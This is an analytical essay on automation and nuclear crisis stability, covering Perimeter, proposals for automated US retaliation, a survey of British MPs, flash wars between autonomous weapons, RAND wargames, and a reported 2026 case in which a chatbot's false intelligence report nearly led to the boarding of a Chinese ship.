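The preventive motive was strong around 1950. The United States had several hundred atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union, which had tested its first in August 1949, had only a few. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the US Navy secretary, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's idea. Its planning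 paper NSC-68 predicted that the danger would become critical in about 1954, but rejected preventive war, partly because bombing might not make the Soviet Union surrender.

Stalin's government taught that imperialism made wars inevitable. In 1956 his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, told the Communist Party's congress that war was no longer inevitable, because the socialist countries had become strong enough to deter an attack. The British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if countries kept building them. He was arguing for limiting the weapons, so he thought the explosions could still be prevented.

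Expecting a war, even for decades, is therefore not enough to cause one. Pessimism helped persuade governments to spend money on the arms race, but it also gave them a reason to set up a hotline and negotiate treaties, which fatalists would have considered a waste of time. Some predictions of war may have failed because people took them seriously and worked to prevent it.

The leaders' outlook was not the only restraint, because hydrogen bombs had also made war more destructive. In the preventive-war condition, a state's chance of winning can fall by at most 1, so no decline in power can justify a war that would do the two sides more damage than everything in dispute is worth. But the prospect of that damage restrains a government only while it believes it can avoid the damage. A leader who was sure that a nuclear war was coming would still have had a reason to strike first if doing so promised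 even slightly less destruction at home.

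## Automated retaliation as a commitment

The threat of nuclear retaliation deters a government only if it expects the threat to be carried out. It might doubt this for two reasons. A surprise attack could kill the enemy's leaders or cut their communications, leaving nobody able to give the order. And a leader who survived might see no point in giving it, because killing millions of people abroad would save nobody at home. A machine that retaliates by itself would remove both doubts, but it would leave leaders no chance to reconsider.

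In 1960 Herman Kahn, the theorist of the escalation ladder, took this idea to its limit. He imagined a "doomsday machine", a device that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer with sensors all over the United States. The computer would set the device off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. The threat would be frightening and hard to doubt, which is what strategists usually want from a deterrent. Kahn still rejected the machine, because nobody could control it and one failure would kill everyone. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built such a machine but has not yet announced it, so it deters nobody.

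Schelling proposed a less drastic kind of threat, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Nobody believes a climber who threatens to jump off a cliff while roped to his companion. But if he starts edging towards the drop, both of them might fall, so the companion may give in.

Suppose two states would each lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and a disputed territory is worth 50 to state A and 15 to state B. A would never choose to fight a nuclear war for the territory. But A can take a step, such as sending warships into contested waters, that carries a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war. That risk is an expected loss of 20 for each side, so A will accept it and B would rather give up the territory. But if each side thinks the other is about to give in, both may keep taking such steps. After ten steps, the chance that one has led to war is about 18 per cent.

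An automated launcher is meant to guarantee retaliation by firing whenever the enemy crosses a set line. But the enemy cannot be sure that the launcher is switched on, and its owner cannot rule out that it will fire by mistake.

### How Perimeter worked

The nearest real equivalent is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. The political scientist Michael Horowitz warns that accounts disagree about how it functioned and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it (Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). His description and the one that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give in *Delegating Destruction* suggest roughly this sequence:

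1. Someone in authority switched the system on.
2. Sensors watched for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still reach the country's leaders.
4. If it could not, it treated them as dead and passed the authority to launch to a more junior officer in a protected bunker.
5. Rockets carrying transmitters broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces.

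The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that Soviet leaders meant to activate their Dead Hand system only in exceptional cases, when they feared losing control of their forces.

Accounts disagree mainly over whether the officer in the fourth step had a real choice. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* says flashes and a surge of radioactivity would have been enough to launch all the remaining missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday*, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book about the system, says Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version in the early 1980s but settled on one in which a few duty officers deep underground made the decision. The second account seems more plausible, and it would explain why stories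 of a fully automatic system persist. Even if the officers had a choice, they might not have refused to launch, since they would have been in a bunker with their country apparently destroyed.

Perimeter may still exist. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who described it as improved and functioning.

Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders as well as frighten Washington. That may explain why the Soviet government did not announce it, since reassuring its own leaders did not require Washington to know about the system. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death does not have to launch at the first alarm. In a later article for War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin argue that Perimeter let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike.

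Under a launch-under-attack policy, a leader orders retaliation after sensors report incoming missiles but before the missiles land. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars then check the report. The president would have less than ten minutes to choose a response. A human still decides, but based on a warning that may be false. Perimeter was safer in that respect because it required actual explosions, even though it automated more of the process.

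### The case for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin argue that the United States may need an automated system because leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes, and a stealthy one on an unpredictable route might be very hard to track.

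They consider three other alternatives. The United States could build forces that can absorb a first strike, for instance by moving missiles by road and rail. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could put its own fast missiles near its rivals, in the hope that shared danger would push everyone towards arms control. Their fourth option is an AI system that detects an attack, chooses among responses the president has already approved, and directs the forces. They say they care less about which option Washington picks than about the shrinking time to respond.

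Their later article explains how this might work. Soon after taking office, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response on its own. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

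Lowther and McGiffin are right that the present arrangement is poor. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the decision during an attack. Thinking through the decision beforehand would probably help, but this supports practice and the manual mode. The automatic mode would act on a warning, as launch under attack does, but without a person who could question the warning.

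To prevent errors, Lowther and McGiffin want several algorithms of different designs to agree before a report goes forward, with a human stepping in if they disagree. How much this helps depends on whether the algorithms make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes 1 harmless event in 100 for an attack. If their errors are unrelated, all three will misclassify the same event only once in a million harmless events. But if all three misclassify 1 harmless event in 1,000 for the same reason, the combined error rate is about a thousand times higher. Shared errors are a serious possibility because, as Horowitz points out, nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train on. Lowther and McGiffin reply that existing sensors collect plenty of data. That data should help software recognise a missile launch, but it helps less in deciding whether the launch begins a war.

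The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported the 2019 proposal under the headline *Strangelove redux* (2019). A reply in *War on the Rocks* called the proposal "a recipe for disaster" and argued that it exaggerated the threat and expected too much of automation.

Lowther and McGiffin's first option, having enough missiles that can survive an attack, is probably the best answer to their fourth, an automatic response. It would let the president wait until it is certain that an attack has happened. They object that waiting means accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership, but an automatic response would not stop missiles already in the air either. Its advantage would have to come from deterring the attack. A government can also prepare for the loss of its leaders by authorising officers to launch if it is destroyed. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025),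 an earlier version of their study, reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances.

The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to bring AI into nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that this is "taking a back seat" to other uses for now, and the United States has pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

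### A survey of British politicians

Perimeter was a defensive system, but a government could also automate a threat to get its way. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested how people in the threatened country might react. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

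Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision himself. Others read that a computer would make it, and that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. For the second survey they dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike. In October 2024 they used this milder wording in a survey of 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom read both versions in random order. The table gives the effect of automating the threat.

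| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower (20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9%) | No significant difference | Support for defying it about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

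Automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia, even though it made them no more convinced that Russia would carry out its threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge. This explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty itself, because someone who simply weighs costs by their probability should treat two 39 per cent risks alike, however shaky the estimates. The researchers also suggest that giving in to a machine might be easier to explain to voters. With 117 MPs, a difference of 9 points amounts to about ten people, so I would want to see the result repeated before relying much on it.

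Automating the threat also mattered less than making it explicit. In the version of the study reported in *Out of the Loop*, MPs first read a vague warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of how well the threat worked, an explicit nuclear threat scored 0.39 points higher than the vague one, and automating the explicit threat added another 0.18 points.

A prime minister in a crisis would have secret intelligence, allies on the telephone and very little time, unlike an MP filling in a questionnaire. The survey also took it as given that the system exists, a question that would dominate a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a government would be unlikely to share its source code to prove its claim and would have every reason to bluff. They argue that a bluff might still work if the target thought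 it could be true. But if the effect shrank in proportion to belief, a claim that MPs gave a one-in-three chance of being true would move them by 3 points instead of 9.

A survey of the target also cannot show whether any leader would hand the decision to retaliate to a machine. Horowitz himself argues that leaders usually want to avoid limiting their own choices.

### Deterrence against accidents

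Suppose a country faces a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear attack each year, and an automated system would cut this to 0.3 per cent. If the system also has a 0.3 per cent chance each year of launching by accident, the total risk of nuclear war rises to about 0.6 per cent a year. Over thirty years, the chance of war rises from about 14 per cent to 16.5 per cent. The system is worth having only if its accident rate is below 0.2 per cent a year, the amount by which it reduces the risk of attack. If the enemy builds a similar system with the same accident rate, the total risk rises to about 0.9 per cent a year.

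Switching the system on only in a crisis improves the trade-off between accident risk and deterrence. If an always-on system has a 0.3 per cent chance of an accident each year, running it for only two weeks a year cuts that to about 0.01 per cent. Even if errors were ten times as likely during a crisis, the annual risk would be about 0.12 per cent. That could be acceptable if most of the danger of attack also falls in those two weeks.

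These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get. A system would have to run for about 1,500 years without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that its accident rate was below 0.2 per cent a year. Engineers can run thousands of simulations instead, but these cover only the situations somebody thought to simulate.

### Who would be tempted

An automated retaliation system reduces the risk of attack more when a country's nuclear forces are vulnerable to a first strike. If its enemies already expect retaliation, the system might cut the yearly risk of attack only from 0.5 to 0.49 per cent, so a yearly accident rate above 0.01 per cent would outweigh the benefit. A country that fears losing all its nuclear forces in a first strike might cut its risk from 2 per cent to 1, so it could rationally accept an accident rate of up to 1 per cent, a hundred times as high.

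This logic underlies Horowitz's main argument, that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate. He links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weakness in conventional forces, while American officials have sounded unenthusiastic. He presents his argument as a prediction to be tested against future evidence. In an early sign consistent with it, North Korea adopted a law in 2022 providing for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though the law does not say that a machine would give the order.

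Dictators have an additional motive to automate retaliation, because they often distrust their own soldiers and a machine would not refuse an order or join a coup. But Horowitz notes that they also like to keep personal control of force, which may make them reluctant at first.

AI could also weaken a state's confidence that its forces would survive a first strike. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and undersea sensors might find submarines. Horowitz doubts that either would work well enough for a disarming attack, because launchers keep moving and the oceans are hard to search. But a government that believed its submarines were exposed would be just as tempted to automate retaliation even if it was wrong.

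Horowitz also expects trust in military AI to pass through three stages. Early on, people overestimate what a new technology can do and stop checking it. After some failures they trust it too little, even though it has improved. With experience, their expectations come to match its real performance.

Horowitz thinks the early period of excessive trust is the most dangerous where nuclear weapons are concerned, because militaries may rely on software that is not ready. Too little trust can also do harm. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better rifles that were already available. A military that ignored a good warning system could likewise lose minutes it needed to discover that an alarm was false. Even so, Horowitz suggests that a little too much doubt may be useful in judging whether missiles are coming.

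The last stage may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast because they see the weather the next day. An attack-warning system may run for decades without an attack, so its operators see its false alarms but never learn whether it would recognise a real attack. Its designers may also replace the software before anyone has learned its faults. The worst case would be a frightened government adopting such a system when people trust it more than its performance justifies.

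### Compared with the plans of 1914

The war plans of 1914 left few options, depended on speed, hid important details from civilians, and interlocked with rivals' plans. Automated systems can differ a great deal on these points.

| | Germany, 1914 | Perimeter | Proposed US automatic mode | Threat in the Estonia survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | One current deployment | Retaliate or not, if the duty officers had a choice | Several, chosen in advance | One |
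| Need for speed | Very high | Low, since leaders could wait | Very high | Very high |
| Secrecy | Chancellor unaware of the Liège attack | Kept from the enemy, not from Soviet leaders | President chooses the responses | Publicly announced |
| What sets it off | Russian mobilisation | Nuclear explosions and silence from the leaders | Warning of an attack | NATO missiles or strike aircraft |

Perimeter differed from the German plan in the most important ways, even though it looks extremely rigid. It gave leaders a reason to wait, and an enemy's precautions could not set it off. The proposed American system would offer more options than the German plan did, but it would also depend on speed, and a false warning could set it off.

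The threat in the Estonia survey most resembles the mobilisations of 1914. NATO could trigger it just by deploying strike aircraft, which it might do as a precaution while still trying to negotiate. Germany mobilised in response to Russian mobilisation in much the same way, but people still had to give the orders.

An automated retaliation system could be unpredictable to a country's leaders even if nobody hid anything from them. Moltke could have told Bethmann about the plan to seize Liège, but the designers of a machine-learning system may not know how it will classify an attack unlike any in its training data. A president could therefore approve every response in advance and still not know which one the system would select.

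In July 1914 the Tsar was able to cancel general mobilisation, though only for a day. Leaders could change their minds about automated retaliation only if the system's designers had given them a way to stop it. But an enemy who knows they can stop it may expect them to do so, which brings back the doubt about retaliation that automation was supposed to remove.

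## Autonomous weapons facing each other in a crisis

Autonomous weapons could affect a crisis before anyone has fired, when two sides' drones and uncrewed ships patrol the same waters. Automated retaliation would come much later, at the end of a crisis, after a nuclear attack or a report of one. Writers on the subject call a runaway exchange of fire between autonomous weapons a "flash war", after the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in American share prices.

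Altmann and Sauer (2017) gave one of the first full versions of the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They imagined a severe political crisis in which two swarms of armed drones operate close together. A swarm under attack has a fraction of a second to evade or hit back, so its software has to act on the first signs of danger. It might fire after mistaking a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. The other swarm would then be under real attack and would fire back.

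Horowitz addressed this problem in "When Speed Kills" (2019). NTI's *Risky Business* reports his view that a country fighting at machine speed can win a conflict faster but also lose it faster. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that machine speed and automation bias could lead to unintended escalation, but says that automation, used properly, could also give leaders more time to decide.

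### The argument step by step

A flash war requires five things to be true at once:

1. Both sides let their weapons choose and attack targets without human approval.
2. The two sides' weapons detect and react to each other.
3. A mistake grows, because each reaction provokes a stronger one.
4. People cannot interrupt the exchange in time.
5. Leaders treat the result as something the other side intended.

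Navies already let machines decide when to fire in one narrow setting, defence against incoming missiles. The Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships, can find and shoot missiles on its own, because one could hit the ship before a sailor approved the shot. The flash-war argument concerns weapons that roam a contested area for hours and may attack crewed ships and aircraft. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events moved faster than human reactions. But he conceded that a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" might make it reconsider. If only one side delegates, people on the other side slow the exchange down, and Altmann and Sauer accept that their flash-war mechanism would not work against an enemy without such weapons.

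Neither side could predict how the two sets of weapons would react to each other. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go against itself and produced strategies that experts called "from an alternate dimension". A military could make its weapons more predictable, but an enemy could then exploit them. Experience would also help less than usual, because both sides would keep replacing their software.

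Larger fleets also produce more false alarms. Suppose each drone mistakes something harmless for an attack once every 10,000 flight hours. If each side keeps 100 drones in the air, together they would average one false alarm every 50 hours, or about seven in a two-week crisis. Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but they would not help once a drone had fired, because the other side's drones would then be detecting a real attack. Johnson adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* that many AI systems may fail at once and keep repeating the error, whereas people tend to make errors one at a time.

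### When reactions grow

How much a false alarm matters depends on how strongly each side's weapons respond. If each response is 1.2 times as strong as the move before it, the twentieth is about 38 times as strong as the first shot. At 0.8 times, the twentieth is about 1 per cent as strong as the first shot, and the exchange dies away. Richardson's model of an arms race has the same dividing line between growth and decay.

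In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove up each other's prices for an out-of-print biology textbook. One set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised the price by about 27 per cent, which would take a $50 book to $24 million in 55 rounds. According to Altmann and Sauer, the price reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened.

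The faster autonomous weapons respond to each other, the more rounds take place before a person can step in. If officers need two minutes to understand a clash and order a halt, weapons that respond every second will complete 120 rounds. If each response is 5 per cent stronger than the last, the responses become about 350 times stronger in that time. But if each response is weaker than the last, speed only makes the exchange die out sooner.

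If each answer is 1.2 times the size of the previous one, an opening shot of one missile and 20 answers add up to about 225 missiles, more than a small group of ships carries. Each missile also takes time to arrive. Because of these limits, the arithmetic fits cyberattacks and radio jamming better than naval gunfire. At sea, a runaway exchange would probably end when the forces in the area were destroyed or out of ammunition. That could still kill hundreds of people, and both governments would then have to decide how to respond.

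Commanders largely decide how forcefully their weapons respond to an attack. Some supporters of autonomous weapons suggest that, because a drone has no life to protect, its designers could program it to hold fire and accept being shot down. But a swarm that waits may lose the battle. Burgess Laird warns in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to a pause in the enemy's attacks by attacking harder, when the enemy had meant the pause as an opening for talks.

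### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. American regulators later found that the fund's program set its selling pace according to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and rapidly sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At the day's low, the Dow Jones index was down more than 9 per cent and about $1 trillion in share value had disappeared, most of it within minutes.

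Then the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The futures price steadied, and most shares recovered within about a quarter of an hour. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, human investors who stepped in during the fall had made it worse by selling too.

American exchanges already had circuit breakers, automatic trading halts introduced after the crash of October 1987. But these covered the whole market, and the fall in 2010 was not quite deep enough to trigger them. Regulators responded by adding halts for individual shares.

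A stock exchange can halt all trading at once, but no authority above states can do the same to two armed forces, as Altmann and Sauer, and also Johnson, point out. A state that paused its own weapons while the enemy's kept firing might lose them. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests a treaty under which every military AI system would halt once fighting grew too fast, judged by measures such as the number of combatants and the spread of the front. The Center concedes that an aggressor might learn to stay just below the limit.

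The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of that afternoon's trades, but militaries cannot undo the sinking of a ship. Regulators learn from small crashes, which Altmann and Sauer say happen every day, whereas militaries have no small wars between swarms to learn from. On the other hand, a trading program can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times, while a missile can be fired only once. The crash is good evidence that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it doesn't show how likely this is between armed forces.

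### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study, included a wargame to explore whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. The study's lead author, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

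The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring much, but the conflict escalated until it killed people, and "it was a different game after that", she said. The machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. RAND concluded that the systems' speed had led to inadvertent escalation.

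This evidence is weaker than it sounds because RAND reported a single game, with no matching game in which the same players had only crewed ships and aircraft. Nobody can therefore say how much of the escalation came from autonomy. Whoever runs such a game also has to decide how the imaginary machines behave, and those assumptions shape the result. Wong values games mainly for raising questions that nobody had thought to ask, and cites Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. The game was useful in that way because it suggested that a fight between machines may stop being low-stakes as soon as one of them kills somebody.

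A later exercise set a similar problem in the South China Sea in about 2030. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, had experts play out a crisis in which an American carrier group came to the aid of the Philippines. The United States and China both deployed large fleets of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argued that existing rules for avoiding collisions suit these machines poorly. For example, the rules at sea call for a lookout on duty, which an uncrewed vessel cannot have.

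Wargames remain the main source of evidence because there is little else to study. In 2026, Horowitz wrote that researchers still lacked the evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability.

### Mobilising by changing a setting

A force of autonomous weapons could mobilise in two ways. It could disperse its drones from their bases to roadsides, islands and ships, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy. Or it could change the weapons' software so that they chose targets themselves instead of needing a person's approval for each one.

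| | Time needed | Can a rival see it? | Can leaders reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilising an army in 1914 | Days or weeks | Yes, at least in part | With great difficulty |
| Dispersing drones | Hours or days | Partly, by satellite | Yes, by recalling them |
| Switching to self-selected targets | Minutes or less | No | Yes, while communications work |

Altmann and Sauer note that the switch between requiring human approval and not requiring it may be no more than a checkbox on a screen. A weapon can look identical from outside in either mode, and its owner could change the software back within minutes of an inspection.

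A rival cannot see a government switch its drones to autonomous operation, so the change cannot alarm it in the way that Russia's mobilisation alarmed Germany in 1914. But a government that has kept its drones under human control has no good way to prove it, and a nervous rival may assume they are autonomous and switch its own weapons too. The players in RAND's game used autonomy settings as signals, but outside a game the other side would have to be told about the change. Announcing it takes almost no money or effort, so it resembles the verbal threats that Fearon contrasted with mobilising troops.

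If both sides can change the setting in seconds, neither gains much by doing it days ahead unless it expects jamming. A drone that has lost contact with its operator cannot receive the new setting. A commander who expects the enemy to open with an attack on communications therefore has to decide beforehand, while there is still a chance of peace, and the enemy can work this out too.

Swarms could also bring back the pressure to strike first. Altmann and Sauer argue that cheap drones attacking from many directions at once would be hard to defend against, which favours whoever attacks first. Laird expects a government facing such weapons to fear a crippling blow with almost no time to respond. In the surprise-attack game described earlier, that fear makes a state readier to strike first. Johnson suggests that a government unsure what its enemy's machines will do may instead behave more cautiously.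 Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether a state's important forces could survive a first strike.

The weapons could cause escalation even if they worked perfectly. Laird imagines NATO swarms attacking air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help drive out a Russian invasion force. NATO would see this as part of a conventional campaign, but Moscow might see it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, because they depend on some of the same radars and communications. Posen had much the same worry about crewed aircraft in the 1980s, so autonomy would add to an old problem.

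Autonomous weapons may be harder to switch off than to switch on. In one of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships, and the fighting then destroys the satellites that relay the submarines' orders. Two weeks later the two sides agree to a ceasefire, but a submarine still out of contact sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans admit that they cannot recall the rest, and China breaks off negotiations. Crewed submarines have also lost contact in wartime, but a captain who surfaced and heard the news on the radio could stop fighting.

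### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

A flash war becomes a real war only if governments respond to it as an attack. There is some evidence that they react less strongly when the first losses are machines. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, national security professionals retaliated less forcefully for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes but then called them off. He said afterwards that they might have killed 150 people, which would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down, and Washington protested without retaliating.

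Leys compares two incidents from 2016. Americans reacted angrily in January when Iran detained ten US sailors in the Persian Gulf, but hardly noticed in December when China seized a US Navy underwater drone. The comparison suggests that the public may react less strongly when no crew is involved, though the two cases also differ in other ways. Governments can also show restraint when people die. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died when his jet collided with an American spy plane. China held the American crew for days, and the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy.

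Governments may send more drones than crewed aircraft into dangerous places because they lose little when a drone is destroyed. Leys suspects that autonomous weapons would make crises over disputed territory more common but less dangerous. Whether the overall risk of serious fighting rises or falls depends on the size of each change. For example, if a state flies 10 crewed patrols a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of a violent incident, and one incident in ten leads to serious fighting, it can expect one serious fight every 50 years. If drones let it fly 50 patrols a year with the same chance of an incident on each, and only 3 per cent of incidents lead to serious fighting, it can expect one every 33 years, even though each incident is much less dangerous.

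Leaders can also blame an attack on a malfunction, which may help them avoid war. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence system near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet with politicians aboard, and Russia says the software may have malfunctioned. Turkey's allies could accept this explanation even though nobody can check it, because it gives them a reason not to fight Russia. This is an advantage over 1914, when no government could plausibly have said that its army had invaded Belgium by mistake. But the excuse would become less believable after a second or third malfunction, and a government that wanted war could ignore it. A state might also fire deliberately and blame the machine.

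The same indifference to lost machines could weaken deterrence. Leys imagines the United States replacing its soldiers on the border between the two Koreas with robotic sentries. Robots cannot die, so they would make a poor tripwire. RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. But it found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment, so allies may care less about the difference than Leys fears.

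### Drones in recent wars

Most drones in recent wars have not been autonomous weapons in the sense used here. In Ukraine, both armies fly huge numbers of small drones by remote control. Some carry software that keeps them on target after jamming cuts the link, but the pilot has usually already picked the target. Iran's long-range Shahed drones, which Russia also uses, need no pilot, but they typically fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch rather than selecting their own targets.

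The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to the conditions for a flash war, because two nuclear-armed states sent large numbers of drones at each other. India's drones included the Israeli-made Harop, which can circle over an area and home in on a radar signal by itself. The fighting escalated from Indian strikes on what India called militant camps to attacks on air bases on both sides, but the governments ordered these steps and then agreed to a ceasefire. Governments also made the decisions to attack in June 2025, when Israel struck Iran with aircraft and with drones it had smuggled into the country, and Iran replied with missiles and drones.

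No publicly known incident in these wars escalated because one side's autonomous weapons reacted to the other's. This is mildly reassuring about drones as armies have used them so far, but it is much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons that react to each other, because people still chose most of the targets. Information from wars is also poor. If two machines exchanged fire for a few seconds over a battlefield where thousands of drones are lost every month, the armies involved might never find out.

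## AI-generated warnings and advice in military command

Software can bring two states close to a clash without controlling any weapon if people act on false information it produces. CNN reported such a case on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report containing a chatbot's false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

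Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, retells CNN's account in detail. Events went roughly like this:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
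5. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
6. Officials looked more closely at the report, found out how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

Language models often state false things plausibly, as the chatbot did here. The analyst missed the error, and the report's standard format, which officers are used to trusting, made it much harder for anyone else to catch. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. People took a second look and prevented the boarding. The cargo ship's slowness probably helped by giving them time, whereas a report of incoming missiles would have given them only minutes.

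CNN based its story on four unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. Other outlets relied on CNN's account, so their reports are not independent confirmation. The episode is credible, but its details remain uncertain.

One source said the mistake "almost started a war", which may be too strong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicted that a boarding would cause a significant diplomatic incident, and an earlier case supports this milder view. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The faulty American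 intelligence had not come from a chatbot. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. However, that inspection took place by agreement, and an armed boarding in the middle of a war could have led to shooting.

### Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre south of Moscow. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

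Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. He also admitted that he had not been sure. He could not order a launch, and his superiors would have had to judge the warning too, so popular accounts often go too far in crediting him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. But if he had reported a real attack, his superiors would have had very little time to question it.

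Petrov knew that he was looking at a machine's output, and the warning seemed odd to him because he had his own idea of what an attack would look like. The officers who read the report on the Chinese ship had neither advantage. The report did not show that a machine had produced it, and its claim must have seemed likely because it matched what they had reason to fear. The United States was fighting Iran partly to keep it from getting nuclear weapons.

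### How often an alarm is right

How reliable an alarm is depends on how common real attacks are as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm in every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. If an attack is under way in 1 check out of 10,000, a million checks will include 100 attacks, and the system will catch 99 of them. It will also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be real.

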